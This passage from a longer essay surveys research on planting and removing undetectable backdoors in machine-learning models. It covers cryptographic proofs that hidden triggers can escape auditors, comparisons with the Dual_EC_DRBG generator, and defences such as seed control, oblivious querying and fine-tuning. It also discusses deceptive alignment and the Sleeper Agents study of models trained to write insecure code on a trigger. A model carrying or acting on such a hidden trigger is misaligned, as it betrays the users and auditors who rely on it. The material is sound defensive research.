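*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some trapdoors would escape every scanner that anyone could feasibly run, including scanners better than today's, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any applicant which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the application. The bank has the model and wants to know whether such a key exists.

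### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an auditor receives a model that came either from honest training or from a trainer who planted a trapdoor. The auditor runs a test that either raises an alarm or doesn't. The test's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

P(alarm, if tampered with) − P(alarm, if honest).

A scanner's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. A scanner that catches 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.9, and one that flags models by coin toss has an advantage of 0.

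Goldwasser and colleagues call a trapdoor undetectable if every feasible test has a negligible advantage. "Feasible" and "negligible" are defined using a security parameter n, which the trainer can increase to hide the trapdoor better. A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n.

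A trapdoor is black-box undetectable if these tests fail when the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. It is white-box undetectable if they fail even when the auditor has a complete description of the model, including every weight.

An auditor with unlimited computing power might still detect either kind. The definition also compares tampered models with honest ones from a particular training method, so theorists need a reference distribution too. Like auditors, they don't have one for most real models.

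### Any classifier, tested from outside

The black-box theorem covers every method of training a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. It assumes only that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out that all cryptographic protocols rely on such functions, so the theorem holds if any cryptography is possible.

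The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. To find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ, the auditor would have to forge a signature. Running more tests therefore doesn't help, and the tampered model does as well as the original on any benchmark. Even someone who had seen many doctored loan applications couldn't produce a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

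This is bad news for an auditor who can only query a model. An auditor who has the weights is better off, because the construction in the proof doesn't disguise the planted component there. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) says that inspection would easily reveal it. But the auditor still couldn't find an input that triggers it, and so couldn't demonstrate what it does. The paper also reports a similar result for language models, by Draguns and colleagues (2024). Nobody can feasibly elicit the hidden behaviour in those models even with the weights, although the weights may reveal that something is there.

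### Simple networks with every weight visible

The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. Its main case is a type of network from 2007 that uses random Fourier features. These networks have a single layer between input and output. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random, and training adjusts only the output layer's weights.

In an honest network of this type, the random weights follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can instead draw them from a distribution with a secret built in, and that no feasible test can distinguish the two distributions. Such a test would also solve certain lattice problems, and new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on those problems being hard. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme, which also used a lattice, exploited a symmetry of that lattice instead of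 solving lattice problems in general.

They proved a similar result for networks with one layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. The proof assumes that nobody can feasibly detect a planted clique, which is a group of points in a large random graph that someone has secretly connected to one another. Eggen and colleagues note that this guarantee is weaker, because the best test's advantage shrinks towards zero but may not be negligible. With an advantage of 1%, an auditor would learn almost nothing from one model, but after testing roughly 10,000 independent models (1/0.01²), the auditor could probably distinguish a supplier who always tampers from one who never does.

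Later work also found a gap in the result for random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that the key holder needs to change an input far less than someone exploiting a model's natural weaknesses. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that anyone can feasibly do better than the key holder without the key, an observation it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The theorem still shows that tampering can be undetectable, but this tampering gives the trainer no power that outsiders lack, so it hardly counts as a trapdoor.

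### Honest training with tampered random numbers

In the white-box theorem, the malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the trapdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer gives auditors the data, the weights and those random numbers.

An auditor could therefore replay the whole training run and get the same weights. There are no harmful documents to find, as there would be with poisoned data, and the only trace is in numbers that pass every feasible test of randomness.

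The auditor can still ask where the random numbers came from, because a trainer who supplies them as a long list can choose them freely. Requiring the trainer to use a standard generator with the auditor's seed prevents this.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three solutions of this kind:

- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that they were drawn correctly.
- Several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate them together.

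These solutions work when the customer specifies the algorithm and the data and the supplier provides only computing power. Often the supplier also provides the expertise and decides what to train and how. Goldwasser and colleagues say this case is considerably harder and leave it to future work.

The theorems also limit what an auditor can certify about robustness, a model's ability to give the right answer when someone changes the input slightly. Suppose some training method always produced perfectly robust models. If a trainer can plant an undetectable trapdoor in such a model, the altered model looks the same to an auditor but gives wrong answers after small changes to any input. No feasible inspection of the finished model could then certify that it is robust.

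### Extensions since 2022

Theorists have since tried to cover more realistic networks. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) use program obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. They prove that any training method followed by a strong form of obfuscation allows a trapdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They extend the idea to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

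The undetectability result assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. They might do so to protect trade secrets or private training data, but a buyer who normally receives ordinary weights would notice an obfuscated network immediately. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and think white-box undetectability is unlikely for arbitrary training methods.

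In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers of the kind people use in practice. They construct the missing reference distribution by adding random noise to the weights of a clean model, with the noise small enough to leave the model's answers unchanged. They prove that if sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is as hard as researchers think, no feasible test can distinguish the tampered model from these noisy clean ones.

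Eggen and colleagues object that real clean models don't contain this noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector shouldn't reject a model that behaves exactly like a clean one. That is reasonable, but an auditor could accept the noise as harmless and still ask why the supplier added it. In their experiments, three existing scanners had an average advantage of only 0.12, but the tampering also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which an auditor who knew how accurate the model should be might notice.

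Eggen and colleagues also studied trained image classifiers. They conjecture that their trapdoor is undetectable, but do not prove it. Detecting it would mean comparing two distributions of weights, and nobody knows either distribution.

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. If the first layer of the network turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, no test has an advantage much above

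√(m/n).

For a million inputs and m = 100, this is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They call this statistical undetectability.

The theorem requires the first layer to be random and stay fixed during training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, keeping similar inputs similar and different inputs different. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. These conditions rule out most ordinary classifiers, which have to compress their data again to produce a few categories.

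Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the trapdoor on a network that turns photographs of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. The key holder can greatly alter any picture and still have the network give it almost the same numbers. Anyone else would have to solve a hard lattice problem to find two such pictures. The demonstration used n = 784 and m = 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little secrecy at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure to future work.

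| Result | Networks covered | What the auditor can examine | What the secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | One layer of random features | Weights, data and random numbers | Hard lattice or clique problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | Weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation |
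| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers, compared with noisy clean ones | Weights | Hardness of sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers | Weights | A conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other constraints | Weights | No unproved assumption |

None of these white-box theorems covers a language model trained in the usual way and released as ordinary weights. Training adjusts all of such a model's weights, which could erase any pattern hidden in the initial random numbers, according to Quanta Magazine. This is only limited reassurance, because nobody has proved that auditors can detect trapdoors in these models either.

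### How far the likeness to Dual_EC_DRBG goes

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the theorists behind the 2022 result, makes the comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG himself. BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* quotes him as calling the generator "one of the most notorious examples" of a backdoor in cryptography and saying that it "was shown to be backdoored". That slightly overstates the public evidence, which shows that a trapdoor was possible but not that anyone held the key.

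In both cases, somebody supplies numbers that are supposed to be arbitrary or random, but can choose them together with a secret. No feasible test of the published numbers reveals whether this happened, and the remedy is to generate the numbers in a way that others can verify.

Holding such a secret doesn't prove bad intentions in either field. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* notes that cryptographers described generators with trapdoors as early as 1983 and used one constructively in a larger protocol. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the secret to prove who trained a model.

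The comparison is less exact for an auditor with unlimited computing power. In Dual_EC_DRBG, honest and rigged choices of Q have the same distribution, so no test of P and Q can do better than chance, however long it runs. In a network with enough random Fourier features, an unlimited search could distinguish tampered weights from honest ones, but that search is infeasible in practice.

The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study are more like Dual_EC_DRBG. Even honestly trained networks contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. A malicious trainer knows how to make such pairs because they chose a secret along with the weights. An auditor can learn almost nothing from inspecting the weights about whether anyone knows how to do this.

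The two kinds of trapdoor also differ in use. The holder of the Dual_EC_DRBG number only has to listen to traffic, which leaves no trace on the victim's system. The holder of a key to a model has to feed it an altered input, which the model's owner can record and examine. An observer who sees one altered input for the trapdoor in random Fourier features can then alter any other input, a weakness the signature-based trapdoor doesn't have.

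### Catching a trapdoor in use

An auditor who can't find a trapdoor in advance may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone enters it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no, and receives a trigger drawn at random from the function's ordinary inputs. The attacker then alters the function to give the opposite answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.

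The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see exactly how the function works, but doesn't have the other version for comparison.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose both the original function and the backdoored one after seeing the trigger, they could pick two that differ on only one or two rare inputs and present either as the original. The defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

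A defender with unlimited computing power can learn a replacement for the suspect function. They sample ordinary inputs, record the function's answers, and use them to predict its answer on the input in question. They repeat this with fresh samples and take the majority prediction. If it differs from the function's actual answer, they flag the input. This works because the altered answers are so rare that most samples contain none of them.

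The samples also have to be large enough to learn from. How large depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With samples of about m = 1/(5ε) inputs and enough votes, the defender's chance of error is at most about 3d/m. If d is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million, m is 200,000 and the chance of error is at most about 1.5%. In general, the defender can be nearly certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

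So a rarer trigger is easier to catch in this game, but harder to find in advance. However, the learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned quickly, but that none exists for general programs of reasonable size if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Obfuscation can hide a trapdoor's activation as well as hide the trapdoor from inspection.

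Some defences require no learning. A decision tree checks single bits of the input, one at a time, until it reaches an answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given endpoint after k checks with probability 2^-k. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million takes 30 or more checks.

Suppose the attacker changes at most one answer in 2^60. Let a be the number of questions the original tree takes to answer the trigger, and b the number the altered tree takes. Any input that matches the trigger in the bits those questions check gets the same answer as the trigger from each tree. The two trees disagree on the trigger, so they disagree on all these inputs, which make up at least a fraction 2^-(a+b) of the total. Therefore a + b must be at least 60. The original tree almost certainly takes fewer than 30 questions, because the trigger is random, so the altered tree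 must take more than 30, which the defender can check by counting.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function reaches its answer. Extending it beyond trees is difficult. They give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a single altered input. Every combination of values occurs at each step at least an eighth of the time, so watching individual steps for unusual combinations would not reveal the alteration.

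These results don't transfer directly to commercial models, whose suppliers can choose their own triggers. But learning a replacement resembles the practical method of Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, who trained a clean model to imitate a suspect one.

Information about how a function was made may also help a defender. In the proof about general programs, a defender who had the secret used to build the altered function could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues are interested in this because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns by itself to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. In that case there would be no attacker or random trigger, and a replacement trained in a similar way might learn the same behaviour. But the developer would have the whole training record, which might be enough to detect the trigger.

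### Why audits are still useful

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume the risk of a trapdoor. That seems right, because scanning alone can't prove that a model is clean. Audits are still useful, though, if some people who plant trapdoors use detectable ones.

In the earlier example, a pass from the scanner lowered the chance of tampering from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. If half of the trapdoors were undetectable, the scanner would flag those only as often as it flags clean models. A pass would then lower the chance only to about one in 1,900, which still nearly halves the original risk. A pass would leave the chance unchanged only if every trapdoor were undetectable.

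Many attackers couldn't insert an undetectable trapdoor. Someone who plants 250 documents on the public web, for example, doesn't control the trainer's random numbers or the final weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think trapdoors from poisoned data probably wouldn't meet their white-box standard, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of such poisoning. A malicious supplier has more options, and Vaikuntanathan says the trapdoors in the 2022 work would be easy to implement. But an auditor with the weights could see the signature-based version, and the white-box versions apply only to simple networks.

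Under these theorems, an auditor can also use evidence that doesn't come from scanning the model. The auditor can insist on choosing the random seed, keep the training record, and monitor the model's inputs once it is in use. With Dual_EC_DRBG, no test of P and Q could have shown whether anyone held the key, but reviewers could see from the specification that a key was possible and that nobody had published a verifiable origin for Q. Those two facts gave them good reason to reject the generator.

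## Replacing or neutralising what cannot be verified

An auditor who can't find out whether anyone holds a secret about an artifact can ask for a change that would make any such secret useless. The AES designers, for example, suggested that suspicious users replace the S-box. The supplier doesn't have to admit anything, and the change works whether or not the secret ever existed.

### New points for Dual_EC_DRBG

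The number that opens the Dual_EC_DRBG trapdoor relates two specific points, P and Q, so it is useless against a device with a different Q. A user who generated new points from a hashed seed, as NIST's standard allowed, could be nearly certain that nobody knew the number relating them, as long as the device actually used those points.

Kelsey knew of nobody who replaced the NSA's points in Dual_EC_DRBG with their own. This is not surprising, because certified products had to use the NSA's. Project Bullrun notes that the standard even recommended the NSA's points as a way to "avoid using potentially weak points".

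OpenSSL, the project behind a widely used encryption library, asked its test laboratory whether it could replace the NSA's points in Dual_EC_DRBG, and the laboratory said no. Certification took about a year on average, and any later change to the code meant new tests, so suppliers had a strong reason to keep the NSA's points. Researchers later found a bug that made OpenSSL's version of the generator unusable outside test mode. Apparently nobody had tried to use it, although it had passed the official tests several hundred times.

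As the Juniper case showed, a new constant protects users only if they can verify its origin and notice a swap.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, suggested generating new points, but warned that users would also have to replace every key they had made with the old ones. Replacing the keys still doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

In 2014 NIST accepted that new parameters might solve the problem, but it removed Dual_EC_DRBG anyway and planned no transition period. It could do this because the standard contained three other generators.

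### Processing the output of a suspect generator

Some users can't replace a generator, for example because it is built into hardware. A common suggestion is to hash its output, so that an attacker never sees the raw numbers. In *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues proved that this can fail. A designer who knows in advance which function users will apply can build a generator that still leaks its internal state after the function is applied. This holds for every such function, including one that throws away most of the bits.

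The solution is for the user to combine each output with a salt, a random string, before hashing it. The attacker may learn the salt, but it must not be available to the generator or its designer. The user therefore has to choose it after the design is fixed and store it where the generator can't read it.

The proof treats the hash as an ideal random function, so an attacker can recognise a hashed output only by guessing the raw output exactly. The attacker may have the trapdoor, so the raw outputs may not look random to them. But two runs from fresh seeds almost never give the same output, because otherwise anyone could distinguish the generator from a truly random one by running it twice. So no single output is likely enough to guess, even with the trapdoor.

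Let δ be the best advantage that anyone without the trapdoor has in distinguishing the generator from random bits. If each output has n bits and the attacker makes g guesses against q outputs, the main term in the bound on the attacker's advantage is

q × g × √(δ + 2^-n).

For q × g = 2^60, δ has to be about 2^-160 to bring this term down to 2^-20. Dual_EC_DRBG has a measurable bias, so it doesn't meet that standard. But the proof uses δ only to show that outputs rarely repeat. That is probably true of Dual_EC_DRBG, so a salted hash should help there too.

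Some simple schemes fail even if the user also keeps the salt secret from the attacker. If the user XORs every output with the same secret string, for example, the attacker can cancel the string by XORing two results. A keyed function that looks random to anyone without the key would work, but as Dodis and colleagues point out, a user who had one could use it to generate random numbers directly.

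Post-processing must also actually run, which Juniper's second generator didn't, because its loop shared a counter with another routine.

### When every component is suspect

*Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary* (Russell, Tang, Yung and Zhou, 2017) addresses a harder case, in which the adversary supplies all the cryptographic components. Its design splits the random number generator into two parts, runs them in isolation and hashes their outputs together. Because neither part has access to the other's output, neither can steer the result. The guarantee holds only if users can isolate the parts and trust the simple code that joins them, and if a tester compares the components with their published specifications.

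*Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (2018) shows how to repair a hash function whose supplied code gives wrong answers on a small fraction of inputs, without having to find those inputs. After receiving the code, the user picks several random strings, XORs each with the input, hashes the results, XORs those hashes together and hashes once more. An attacker can then no longer rely on a wrong answer planted at one chosen input, even if the strings are public.

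### Removing a model's trapdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to trained models. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo a number such as 1,000, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 38, and asks the program for 7 + 38 and 5 − 38. It returns 45 and 967. The user then asks for 45 + 967 and gets 12. The program never receives 7 + 5 as an input, so an error planted there has no effect. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The majority answer from 101 repetitions, each with a new random number, is right about 99% of the time.

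This works because addition has a known structure. For models, Goldwasser and colleagues likewise assume that the true answers have some structure. They assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average, which the buyer can test.

Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the input, as when a price is a sum of fixed amounts for each feature. To get an answer for an input x, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x. Each on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so the model's answers to both are probably good. If the model gives 13 at distance 2 from x and 15 at distance 3, extending the line back to x gives an estimate of 9. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

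The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, and the defender needs no labelled data. But the random inputs tend to lie far from x and close together, which magnifies small errors. For a linear function of n features, the basic theorem requires the model to be 20n times as accurate on most inputs as the defender needs the answer to be. With 1,000 features, that is 20,000 times. An attacker can still move the answer within the permitted margin.

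Another method covers yes-or-no functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which each record whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones. If the function is a shallow decision tree, every parity that appears in the sum has a fairly large weight, so the defender can recover the same list of parities from any sufficiently accurate model, whether or not it has a trapdoor. The defender takes only this list from the suspect model and estimates the weights from trusted data.

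"Sufficiently accurate" is a strict condition. The theorem allows an error rate of about one in 2,300 for trees limited to three questions per input, and about one in 38 million for trees limited to ten.

These methods guarantee that the supplier's choice of model has almost no influence on the final answer, even if the model contains an undetectable trapdoor. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over inputs close to x, does not provide this protection, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all of those inputs.

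However, both methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that if the true answers have no structure, the defender might as well train a new model. They leave open whether suitable structure is common in real data, and nobody has shown that it exists for the tasks people give language models.

### Further training on trusted data

The usual remedy for a language model is to train it further on data the buyer trusts, in the hope that it will unlearn any trapdoor. Standard safety training failed to achieve this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Methods designed specifically to remove trapdoors have since done much better, at least on trapdoors that researchers planted themselves.

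Removal is easiest when the auditor has found the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a reconstructed trigger to guide 600 steps of training on 512 ordinary prompts. On average, the share of triggered prompts that produced the planted behaviour fell from 95% to 1%, while the quality score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56.

Blocking a known trigger is enough if it is a single word, but some trapdoors respond to a grammatical pattern or a writing style, which an attacker can use in any number of different texts. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can learn the general rule for recognising triggers if the attacker planted the trapdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure taught the model this rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples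 can run the same procedure and get a model that also recognises triggers.

In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every trapdoor that worked for the attacker. When a secret key made the rule too hard to learn, the attack failed as well. This is encouraging for defence against poisoned data, but the defender still has to collect the examples. The proof also doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the undetectability theorems.

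When the trigger is unknown, researchers can plant a second trapdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore it. This should also remove the original trapdoor if both rely on the same internal mechanism. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that one such method, Locphylax, reduced attack success to between 3% and 6% on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports a reduction to about 1%, but the effect weakened when the two trapdoors had different tasks, which is a problem because an auditor usually doesn't know the original trapdoor's task.

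*BackFlush* (2026) also reports attack success of about 1% with its own method, but earlier methods did worse in its tests. Locphylax only partly removed most trapdoors, another method left attack success between 27% and 35%, and a third left it at about 44%. Auditors should therefore be cautious about removal rates that only a method's inventors have measured.

The effect of removing a trapdoor on a model's other abilities varies. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that removal caused no loss of ability beyond what planting the trapdoor had already caused. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied trapdoors that slant a model's opinions, found that removing them from the model itself risked a serious loss of ability. A defence that used a second model to help control the output worked better, though it also had difficulties.

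Even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor also can't measure the success rate for an unknown trigger, because without the trigger the model behaves normally both before and after the treatment.

### Why a table is cheap to replace and a model is not

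A PC can find a good new 256-byte S-box in about half an hour, or compute one from a rule almost instantly, and an auditor can then measure its main properties exactly. Getting everyone who exchanges messages to switch to the new S-box is harder, especially if manufacturers have built the old one into hardware.

A language model has no such short list of properties. The buyer wants it to write, translate, program and do many other things that nobody has fully specified, so a replacement needs extensive testing and will still behave differently in some cases. The replacement also has to be trained from scratch, which would cost about $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model and far more for the largest commercial models.

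Trusted inputs for a new model are not easy to find either. The buyer can inspect the training code and take the seed from a public source, but can't read all the data. Training a new model therefore removes anything the old supplier hid in the weights, but not the risk from poisoned documents.

### Detecting, neutralising or rejecting

| Choice | Main cost | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
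| Scan the model and accept a pass | Computation and work on false alarms | That the scanner could have found the trapdoor |
| Train the suspect model further | Some computation and perhaps some lost ability | That an unknown trigger no longer works |
| Compute answers from random queries | Several queries for each answer | That the true answers have the required structure |
| Train a new model | Millions of dollars or more | That the new data are clean |
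| Switch to another supplier | New tests and integration | That the new supplier is honest |
| Replace a cipher's constant | Little computation, but new certification | That the device uses the new constant |

An auditor can combine these methods. Scanning first makes sense because a reconstructed trigger makes removal easier and lets the auditor measure how well it worked. If the scan finds nothing, further training on trusted data may still be worthwhile for a model that will handle sensitive work, but the auditor should describe it as a precaution, not as proof that the model is clean.

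The more a replacement costs, the more suspicion it takes to justify rejecting the original. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one model in 1,000 has a trapdoor, and that training a new one for $2.75 million would remove the risk entirely. Retraining would be worth the money only if a trapdoor would cause more than $2.75 billion in damage. The standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG already offered alternatives, so even a small chance that someone knew the secret number was reason enough to stop using the generator.
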